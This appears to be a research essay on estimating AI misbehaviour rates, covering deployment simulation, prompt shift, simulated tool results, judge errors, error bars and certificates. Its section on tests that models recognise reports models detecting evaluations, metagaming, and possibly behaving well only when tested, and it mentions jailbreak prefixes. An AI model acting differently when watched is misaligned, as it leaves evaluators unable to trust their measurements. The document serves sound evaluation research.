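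The five steps leave out some revisions to the forecasts. Williams and colleagues registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They replaced it on 20 April, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic. They report that nobody on the team had looked at the results by then. They later corrected two mistakes, one of which had understated GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts and so made the simulation look better. The simulation didn't significantly outperform the old rates in any version. Its average score was better than that of estimates from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues made one of the corrections after seeing the results, so they don't treat this as confirmation.

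Those estimates from Challenging Prompts use the same idea as Hewlett-Packard's conversion factor. For each kind of content, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating three earlier models' test scores to their real rates, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into an estimated rate. The estimate for violence was close, at 12.1 per 100,000 against a real rate of 13.7. The estimate for non-violent crime was only 0.7 against a real rate of 11.4, because GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt in that category but still failed in real use.

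### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different prompts, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the released model runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations and again on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Write s(D) for a simulated rate and r(D) for a real one. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

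s(D_old) / r(D_new) = [s(D_old) / s(D_new)] × [s(D_new) / r(D_new)].

The first ratio on the right compares two simulations that differ only in their prompts, so it measures the effect of changing the prompts. The second compares simulated and real replies to prompts from the same distribution, so it measures the fidelity of the simulation. The two effects can offset each other. If the change in prompts doubles the forecast and poor fidelity halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

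The simulation's poor fidelity caused most of the largest errors. With perfect fidelity, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that fidelity was poor mainly because the simulation didn't run on the software that serves users. They have since fixed this.

Replacing one release's prompts with the next release's changed every rate by a factor of about 2.5 or less, far below the seventyfold gap in sexual content between OpenAI's difficult and representative conversations. This is fairly encouraging for using real traffic as D, but an error of 2.5 times could still change the outcome of a close release decision.

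### Whose use the sample covers

The 1.3 million conversations come only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and only from the "Thinking" versions of those models. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT users can choose for individual conversations, and traffic from OpenAI employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and outside developers who build on the models. They also excluded the coding product Codex from this part of the study and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file.

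Some of these exclusions could affect the rates considerably. People may well use Temporary Chats for things they don't want on record, and a model that reads a user's files has more opportunities to misreport what they contain. The comparison after release can't detect such differences, because it applies the same filters to the new model's traffic. Even a forecast that is perfect for the filtered traffic could therefore be wrong for a bank that uses the model through its own software.

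Researchers outside OpenAI can't see this traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with public conversations. They used WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by giving people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their consent. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the resulting rates with those in real use. The simulated rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the simulation used OpenAI's recent traffic. The WildChat rates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

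This is surprisingly accurate for prompts that were two to three years old and came from volunteers. It suggests that many reasonable samples of real use give rates of the same order of magnitude for ordinary conversation. The match is much worse for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times as large for six such behaviours as for the rest. WildChat has few prompts of that kind. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

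Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. They sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, whose simulated conversations target serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

This is some of the best evidence that a comparison between models can hold when D changes drastically. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts, that appear in both tests. If the second explanation is right, the agreement provides little evidence about rarer behaviours such as sabotage. The models also came out at different times and newer ones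 generally did better, so both methods may largely be separating old models from new ones. Comparing two rival models released in the same month would be a harder test.

### Rates that change within a release

Real use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates and found that the rate of the median behaviour varied more within a single release than between releases, but the behaviours with the largest variation changed more between releases.

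They could not tell how much of this variation came from users, because OpenAI sometimes updates a model's standing instructions after release, which could change the rates even if people sent the same messages. Either way, a rate measured in real use needs a date. The real rates for GPT-5.4 in the table above come from two weeks in March 2026, and two weeks in May might have given different ones. If the rate of a behaviour varies by a factor of two from week to week, which of two models appears to have the higher rate can depend on the weeks an evaluator compares.

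Prompts drawn from a long period cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal changes, such as in students' homework, but prompts from a short, recent period are closer to those the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues used long periods for their forecasts but later concluded that recent data might have been better.

Finally, even a fixed set of conversations can yield several distributions, depending on how researchers sample it. Williams and colleagues gave each user message the same chance of selection, so people who send many messages influence the rate more than they would if each user or each conversation counted equally.

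### Prompts that depend on the model

In real use, as in Bloom's conversations, a model's replies influence the prompts it gets next. A model that asks many questions gets many answers, and a user whose request is refused may reply angrily or try a more cunning version of it.

Deployment simulation captures only part of this. The new model writes only one reply, continuing a conversation in which the old model wrote all the previous ones. Suppose the new model would have made a false claim in its second reply and defended it in its fifth. A simulation of the fifth reply could miss this, because the old model may never have made the false claim. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but they describe these experiments as preliminary. Simulating several turns also requires a simulated user, and language models don't imitate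 users very accurately.

People also change what they ask for when a model improves. Suppose that users ask a model routine questions and give it long coding tasks, that a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one on both, and that users respond by giving it more coding tasks.

| | Rate on routine questions | Rate on coding tasks | Share of coding tasks | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
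| Old model, old use | 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 0.195% |
| New model, old use (the forecast) | 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 0.098% |
| New model, new use | 0.05% | 1% | 20% | 0.24% |

The simulation predicts that the rate will halve, but it rises by almost a quarter. Both results are correct. The new model is better on any fixed D, so the forecast can be used to judge whether it is safer than the old one. Estimating how many failures to prepare for requires the last row, which depends on how users will react and can't be calculated from old conversations.

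The change in rates in real use therefore has two parts:

r_new(D_new) − r_old(D_old) = [r_new(D_old) − r_old(D_old)] + [r_new(D_new) − r_new(D_old)],

where the subscript on r names the model. The first bracket is the effect of changing the model while the prompts stay the same, and the second is the effect of the change in prompts. In the example, they are −0.098 and +0.143 percentage points. A company that reports only the rates before and after a release combines the two, and could easily present a change in its customers as a change in its model.

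For the GPT-5 series, the effect of the shift in prompts seems to have been modest, with errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that this will hold when a model gains new abilities or tools. That seems right, because the releases they studied were months apart and did broadly similar jobs. Old chats would be a poor guide to the behaviour of a model that had just gained the ability to run a user's business for a week.

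### Simulating the results of tools

Tools make the dependence stronger. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request, and each result becomes part of the prompt for its next step. Under the definition of a prompt used here, an unrealistic tool result is therefore an error in D as well as a lack of fidelity. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so such errors can matter a great deal for safety.

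An unreleased model using the real tools might delete files or leak information before OpenAI had found out whether it does such things. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They tested this method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had run the original sessions, and GPT-5.5 stood in for the unreleased model.

To check the realism, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the beginning of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra resources. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. With all of these, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the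 time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a strong result for a difficult setting, but Williams and colleagues refined the simulator against this particular judge over eight rounds, and a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The simulator also has no recorded results to copy when the new model takes a different route from the original session, so it is probably least reliable where the two models behave most differently. Williams and colleagues also tested the easiest case, in which the old and new models are the same, by using GPT-5.4 to simulate its own sessions. OpenAI describes the resulting misbehaviour rates as "just about" within the error bars of the real ones.

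### Tests that models recognise

Another argument for real prompts is that models can often tell when a prompt comes from a test. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how its work will be monitored or graded.

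| Source of prompts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

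On each of the traditional tests, the copy classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real traffic were understandable, because the users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning on SWE-Bench, although the copy recognised every one of those transcripts as a test. The 26.8% figure for scheming depends heavily on how one weights the 15 tests it pools. One of them, about sabotaging safety research, supplied some 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and nearly all the mentions. In eight of the 15, the model never mentioned being tested, and the average would be about 4.5% if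 each test counted equally.

Recognition matters for the measured rate only if it changes what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a monitor rated from 0 to 100 how much metagaming affected the model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the tests for scheming and 0.08 in real use. These ratings rely on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may be incomplete.

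A test that the model recognises still measures p(x) correctly for the prompts it contains, but the results may not carry over to other prompts. If a model behaves well whenever it sees signs of a test and badly otherwise, no number of recognisable tests will reveal the bad behaviour. Making the tests more varied, or weighting the scenarios by how often similar situations occur in real use, won't help as long as the prompts still look like tests.

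Prompts from real conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognising a test, as the first two rows of the table show. That comparison favours real prompts, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. Williams and colleagues also measured recognition in ordinary chats, which have no simulated tools that could reveal the test.

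### When harm is concentrated in unusual use

Even a perfect forecast of the average rate might not be what an evaluator needs. Averaging over real use gives each message the same importance, although some failures do far more damage than others. If h(x) is the harm that results when the model misbehaves on prompt x, the expected harm per prompt is

H(D) = Σ D(x) · p(x) · h(x).

The rate of a behaviour is proportional to the harm it causes only if the harm per failure doesn't depend on which prompts the model fails on. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice on one prompt in 1,000, and in 99% of these cases the user was just curious and no harm results. A new version that halves the rate for curious users but doubles it for other users would have an overall rate about 48% lower, but would do twice as much harm.

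Software engineers deal with this partly by sorting failures into severity classes and estimating a rate for each, as Musa and Ackerman suggest. OpenAI's 20 categories do something similar by separating the rates for failures as different as extremism and needless requests for confirmation. But severity also varies within a category. OpenAI's harassment category, for example, covers both hostile language and threats.

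An average can also hide a high rate among a small group of people. One of the 20 categories covers replies that reinforce a user's delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. GPT-5.4's rate in real use was 5.2 per 100,000 replies, or 0.0052%. If users who hold such beliefs send one message in 1,000, and all the failures occur in replies to them, then 5.2% of the replies they receive are failures, a thousand times the average. The higher rate matters more to their families and doctors. The average is still useful for estimating the total number of failures, which would be about 5,200 in 100 million replies however the failures are distributed among users.

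Deliberate misuse is even harder to represent. Attackers look for prompts on which a particular model fails, so their part of D depends on the model more than other users' parts do. Old conversations contain attacks on the old model, including some that no longer work, but not the attacks people will devise for the new one. A method that reliably extracts dangerous instructions may account for a tiny share of messages the day after release and a much larger share once someone publishes it.

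Williams and colleagues recommend deployment simulation for common failures but continue to rely on adversarial tests for rare and severe ones, partly because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. Using both methods is sensible, but it means that real use can't serve as the single correct D, even for one company and one model.

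## From a sample of prompts to a population

An evaluator who has chosen a distribution D can still test only some of its prompts, so the measured rate will differ from r(D) by chance. An error bar should show how large that difference is likely to be. The correct size of the error bar depends on whether the evaluator wants to describe only the tested prompts or all of D.

### One result, two error bars

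NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy comes from its February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages).

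Evaluators commonly calculate an error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST finds that this method is valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. It finds that the error bars are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Scores vary partly because some questions are harder than others, and this variation adds uncertainty only to a claim about the wider set.

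For a behaviour, the corresponding estimands are the average p(x) over the tested prompts and the average over all of D, which is r(D).

### Variance between and within prompts

Suppose that 10% of the prompts in D always trigger a behaviour and the rest never do. An evaluator draws 100 prompts and collects 50 replies to each, or 5,000 in total. If the replies were independent, the standard error of the measured rate would be √(0.1 × 0.9 / 5,000), or about 0.4 percentage points. But all 50 replies to a prompt turn out the same way, so 49 of them add no information. The test therefore has only 100 independent observations, and its standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. If the measured rate is 10%, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%, compared with about 9% to 11% if all the replies were treated as independent.

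The same data give the exact rate on the 100 tested prompts, because repeating the test on them would produce the same result.

In general, if an evaluator draws n prompts independently from D and collects m replies to each, the variance of the measured rate is

Var = σ²_between / n + σ²_within / (n · m).

Here σ²_between is the variance of p(x) across the prompts in D, and σ²_within is the average of p(x) · (1 − p(x)), which measures how inconsistently the model responds to the same prompt. The standard error is the square root of Var. Collecting more replies per prompt reduces only the within-prompt term. For a claim about a fixed list of prompts, the between-prompt term disappears.

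The two variances always add up to r(1 − r), so models with the same rate can differ only in how they divide this total. Each model in the table has a rate of 10%.

| Per-prompt probability p(x) | σ²_between | σ²_within | Standard error, 100 prompts × 50 replies | Standard error, 5,000 prompts × 1 reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every prompt | 0 | 0.09 | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% on a fifth of prompts, otherwise 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.0 points | 0.4 points |
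| 100% on a tenth of prompts, otherwise 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 3.0 points | 0.4 points |

For a fixed number of replies, drawing new prompts is therefore never worse than repeating old ones. Repeats make sense when producing a new prompt takes much more work than getting another reply. If it takes c times as much, the most efficient number of replies per prompt is √(c · σ²_within / σ²_between). With c = 100, that is about 11 for the model in the middle row.

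With repeats, researchers can also separate the two variances. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that anyone who compares prompts using only one reply to each can mistake the model's randomness for an effect of the prompt.

NIST separated the variance within questions from the variance between questions for two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, on each of which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other of arguments that the models must judge logically valid or invalid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator would therefore need more table questions than logic questions to estimate generalized accuracy equally well, even though the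 average scores are about the same.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language have known about this mistake since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark called treating the particular words in an experiment as if they were the whole language the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark borrowed from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Each result will probably hold up with new participants and the same words, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

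In a test of a language model, the prompts correspond to the words, and repeated replies correspond to the participants. Collecting more replies to the same prompts is like recruiting more people to read the same few nouns.

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson showed in simulations that two common statistical tests can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. A tenfold increase would raise a false-positive rate of 5% to 50%. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that most researchers would doubt a brain-imaging study with five very different people in each condition, yet many make essentially the same mistake when choosing stimuli.

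Ball and colleagues demonstrated the fallacy with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In 500 trials, they asked it how often "mango" appeared in a random list of 20 items, each either "mango" or "peach". It was right 48.2% of the time, and the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. Accuracy rose to 76.2% when they put the list before the question instead of after it, and fell to 29.6% when they kept the original wording but replaced the two fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra". The 4.4-point margin is correct for random lists of mangoes and peaches with the original wording, but far too small for a claim about how well GPT-4 counts. Newer models probably count better, but the same reasoning would still be wrong.

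A more recent study, GSM-Symbolic, has the same layout as the 100 prompts with 50 replies each. It took 100 school mathematics questions and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. All 25 models tested tended to do worse on the variants, and the researchers took this as a sign that models don't really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and allowed for variants of the same question having a similar difficulty. Only 8 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and controlling for this left only 4 of those 8 changes significant. The 5,000 variants therefore provided much less evidence than their number suggests. The other models may still have been affected, since 100 questions may be too few to detect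 a small drop.

### Mixed models and further levels of sampling

Both NIST and Długosz and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression in which each question has its own random effect. For a behaviour, a simple version is

log[ p(x) / (1 − p(x)) ] = a + u_x,

where a sets the general level and u_x is the extra tendency of prompt x to trigger the behaviour. The method assumes that the values of u_x follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. A wide curve means that prompts differ greatly.

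On NIST's benchmarks, this method and simple averaging gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but this method's error bars were narrower. It can also identify unusual questions. For example, questions that GPQA-Diamond's writers had labelled as harder were often no harder for the models. But the method relies on more assumptions, and its assumption of a bell curve looks doubtful for rare behaviours. If a few prompts always trigger a behaviour and the rest never do, the values of u_x are infinite and no bell curve fits them.

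The evaluator also has to decide what to treat as random, which is part of defining the estimand. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions and prompt wordings as random, to cover others that "might have been drawn". It treats the model and its temperature as fixed, because evaluators usually choose these deliberately.

Prompts can also come in related groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for this clustering, and finds that on popular benchmarks they can be more than three times as large as standard errors that treat prompts as independent. For example, if the six pressure versions of each PropensityBench scenario always had the same outcome, the standard error would be √6 (about 2.4) times as large as for independent tasks.

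Adding prompts can't remove uncertainty that comes from sources other than the choice of prompts. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied 22 benchmarks for AI agents. Each model worked through a "scaffold", the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold, and 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models across scaffolds. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because the benchmarks used so few scaffolds.

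The same reasoning applies to tools like Bloom, where a language model writes the test prompts. Suppose the behaviour rate has a standard deviation of 5 points across the models that could write the prompts. With a single writer, the standard error of the estimated average rate across all of them can't fall below 5 points, however many prompts it writes. With four writers, the minimum is 2.5 points. An evaluator who cares only about one writer's prompts can ignore this variation, but then shouldn't present the result as a general rate of the behaviour.

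### When a test finds no cases

If a test finds no cases of a behaviour, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. The evaluator can instead work out how high the rate could be before finding no cases would be surprising. If the evaluator draws n prompts independently from D and runs the model once on each, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − r)^n. This equals 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that r(D) is below 3/n.

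If a thousand prompts all get harmless replies, an evaluator can put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the rate of harmful ones. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 prompts, all with harmless replies, unless the evaluator is willing to extrapolate beyond the sample.

The n in this rule is the number of prompts, not replies. If 100 prompts produce 50 harmless replies each, the guaranteed limit is 3% (3/100), not 0.06% (3/5,000). If 2% of the prompts in D always trigger the behaviour, a sample of 100 prompts would miss all of them about 13% of the time.

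The 95% confidence level means that if the rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no cases of the behaviour in n prompts would be less than 5%. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand.

The limit also applies only to prompts drawn from D. If 1% of the probability shifts in real use to prompts on which the model might always misbehave, a limit of 0.3% rises to 1.3%.

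### Replies, conversations and users

Evaluators can count failures per reply, per conversation or per user. If the model fails on a share p of replies, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k replies is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of showing the behaviour, the chance that it appears at least once is about 2% in a conversation of 20 replies and 63% for a user who receives 1,000 replies. Attack tests similarly count a goal as reached if any of many attempts succeeds.

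Failures are rarely independent, partly because users differ. Suppose that 1% of users get a failure in 10% of their replies and everyone else gets none. The rate per reply is still 0.1%, but after 20 replies each, only 0.88% of users have seen a failure, less than half of what the formula predicts. One failure can also lead to another. A model that has invented a fact may go on to defend it, because its earlier reply is part of the next prompt.

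The probability of failure can also change as a conversation goes on. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but its safeguards can become less reliable after many messages. A failure rate measured in short conversations would then be too low for long ones.

Without assuming independence, the chance of at least one failure in k replies still lies between p and k · p, where p is the average chance of failure over all k replies, including the late ones. For 20 replies with p = 0.1%, that is between 0.1% and 2%. For rare failures, the result of the independence formula is very close to the upper end, so it works as a worst case rather than a best guess.

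A guarantee that holds for every reply also weakens quickly over a conversation. If each reply has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before it, then the chance that all replies are safe is at least about 82% over 20 replies and about 37% over 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) calls such a bound naive and derives tighter ones from the structure of conversations.

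Some harms don't have a rate per reply. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe even though each exchange is acceptable on its own, for example because the answers are dangerous only in combination. A judge who reads one reply at a time would report a rate of zero for these harms.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common signs of distress are in what users write, both per user and per message. The estimates don't measure failures by the model, but they show how much a rate depends on the unit counted.

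| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is between three and seven times the share of messages. If every user sent 25 messages a week and the signs of psychosis or mania were scattered at random, about 0.25% of users would show them. The actual figure of 0.07% would mean that the signs are concentrated in fewer people, who each send between three and four such messages a week on average. The two figures for suicide also use different criteria. The figure for users counts only those who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

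Planning a crisis service requires the number of users, while estimating how many replies to review requires the number of messages. The choice of unit also affects the error bar. Messages from one person tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 messages from 200 people contain less information than 10,000 messages from 10,000 people.

### Errors by the judge

Everything so far assumes that the judge is always right. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of real cases that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Then

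measured rate = TPR · r + FPR · (1 − r).

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 replies, and the judge catches every case but also flags 0.1% of harmless replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it will flag the one real case and about 100 harmless ones, so the measured rate is about 101 per 100,000. A larger sample only makes the evaluator more certain of this wrong figure. OpenAI compares its estimates of distress to medical tests for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

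False positives also hide differences between models. If a second model misbehaves ten times as often as the first, in 10 of every 100,000 replies, the same judge flags about 110 replies per 100,000, only 9% more than the first model's 101. For common behaviours, missed cases usually matter more than false positives. If the true rate is 20%, and the judge catches 90% of cases and has the same FPR of 0.1%, the measured rate is 18.1%.

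An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for r:

r = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For rare behaviours, this correction is very sensitive to the FPR. In the example with 101 flags per 100,000 replies, an evaluator who thinks the FPR is 0.09% instead of 0.1% will estimate a rate of about 11 per 100,000, eleven times the true rate. Measuring the FPR with a standard error as small as the true rate would take about 10 million replies known to be harmless.

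Having people check the flagged replies is much easier. In the example, they would read about 101 of every 100,000 replies and find the one real case. This removes the false positives but doesn't find the missed cases, which are hard to find because they are scattered among all the replies the judge passed.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. When mental health clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A judge's error rates may also depend on the prompts. It may rarely flag harmless replies about cooking but often flag harmless replies about medication, so a false positive rate measured on one distribution of prompts might be wrong for another.

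### Certificates for a stated distribution

Some researchers publish the prompt distribution together with a statistical guarantee, which they call a certificate. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLMCert-B, which tests whether a model responds differently to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention.

1. Take a small set of such prompts, for example the same unfinished sentence about a man and about a woman.
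2. Draw a random prefix from a specified distribution and add it to each prompt in the set.
3. Run the model on every prompt and have an automated detector check the replies for bias.
4. Repeat with new prefixes, and use the number of unbiased results to calculate a range for their probability.

The last step uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method that produces intervals containing the true probability at least 95% of the time. Each certificate used 50 draws. Even if all 50 results are unbiased, the interval only establishes that the probability of an unbiased result is at least 93%. This bound is slightly weaker than the 3/n rule's because the interval also allows for errors in the other direction.

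The certificates depend heavily on the prefixes. In one test, based on sentences about people's professions, the small model Mistral-7B had an average interval of 92% to 100% with prefixes made of random tokens. The interval was 22% to 42% with prefixes assembled from known jailbreaks, which are texts written to get round a model's safety training. These results don't conflict, because each applies to a different, stated distribution of prefixes.

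Any errors the judge makes carry over into the certificate. The bias detector in this test matched human judgements in 76% of cases, so the intervals bound the probability that the detector finds bias, not the probability of bias itself.

A later paper, *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), makes the distributions easier to write down by providing a programming language for them. The evaluator represents possible scenarios as a network and specifies how to draw random parts of it and convert them into prompts. To test long conversations, for instance, the evaluator can make each point in the network a harmful question, link related questions, and turn a random path through the network into a conversation. Using one such program, *Lumos* reports with 95% confidence that the small model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial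 prompts. A related paper, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), certifies how often models answer questions correctly, including when the prompt contains natural noise.

Other certificates cover different quantities. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds p(x), the probability of a harmful output on one fixed prompt, which does not depend on D. *BEAVER* (2025) starts with such bounds for individual prompts, uses a threshold to classify each prompt as risky or not, and estimates the share of risky prompts in D. In a privacy test, that share was at least 42% for each of five models, with 95% confidence. The share of risky prompts is not a behaviour rate, because a prompt can count as risky even if the model usually responds safely to it.

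If D is written as a program, anyone can inspect it, criticise it and rerun it with changes. But the guarantee covers only the inference from the sample to D. The 42% figure is for prompts that combine requests with adversarial instructions from a bank prepared for the test, all weighted equally. A different bank could give a very different figure with an equally valid guarantee.

### Which prompts count as similar

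Error bars for generalized accuracy assume that the tested questions are a random sample from a wider population, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". When an evaluator draws prompts from a program or from logs of real use, the population is real enough that anyone can draw from it again. But 500 prompts about deception written by a few researchers are not a random sample. The researchers can still calculate an error bar, though the population it refers to is, at best, the prompts they might have written on another day.

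Statisticians have long objected to this practice. In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) discuss social scientists who generalise from their data to a larger context. In the abstract of a 2012 reprint, they call statistical inference from convenience samples, meaning cases that were easy to collect, "a risky business". They argue that no statistical technique can achieve much without a deep understanding of how the data were produced.

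*Validity*, a text on AI measurement from Stanford, gives the example of a coding benchmark that has very stable scores but takes its questions from a popular tutorial website. If the top models are those trained on that website, a narrower error bar will not make the benchmark a better measure of coding ability. Similarly, if an evaluator's idea of "similar prompts" leaves out long conversations, adding a thousand short ones will make the rate more precise but give no information about the long ones.

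An evaluator can test part of this assumption by asking several teams to write prompts independently and treating the teams as another level of sampling, like the writer models in the earlier example. If the teams' rates differ, the error bar widens to reflect the difference. But teams that have read the same papers and heard about the same failures may get similar rates and still overlook much of what people send to a model.

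## Estimating behaviours too rare to appear in a test

A test of 1,000 prompts that finds no failures can rule out only rates above about 0.3%. Even deployment simulation misses failures too rare for its sample. To estimate lower rates, evaluators can extrapolate from near misses, or deliberately make the behaviour common and correct the estimate for this afterwards.

### Rare prompts and rare replies

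A behaviour rate r(D) of one in a million may come from rare prompts, if one prompt in a million always triggers the behaviour and the rest never do. It may also come from rare replies, if every prompt x has a one-in-a-million chance p(x) of triggering it.

A behaviour with an overall rate of one in a million might have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any reply, or it might appear every time but only for one prompt in a million. A test that collects 1,000 replies to each of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in the first case. In the second case the chance is only 0.1%, because the test would have to include one of the rare prompts. The risks differ too, because an attacker can reuse a rare prompt, while rare replies turn up by chance, whoever is asking.

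Many models that look safe occasionally give harmful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With random sampling switched off, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When Angell and colleagues switched it on and drew 10,000 replies to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

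### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues developed a forecasting method for rare prompts that uses the fact that some prompts come closer than others to triggering a behaviour, even if none triggers it during the test.

1. Draw m prompts from D and estimate p(x) for each.
2. Convert each p(x) into a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p(x) and puts very different probabilities on a manageable scale. A p(x) of 10^-40 has a score of about −4.5, and a p(x) of 1% has a score of about −1.5.
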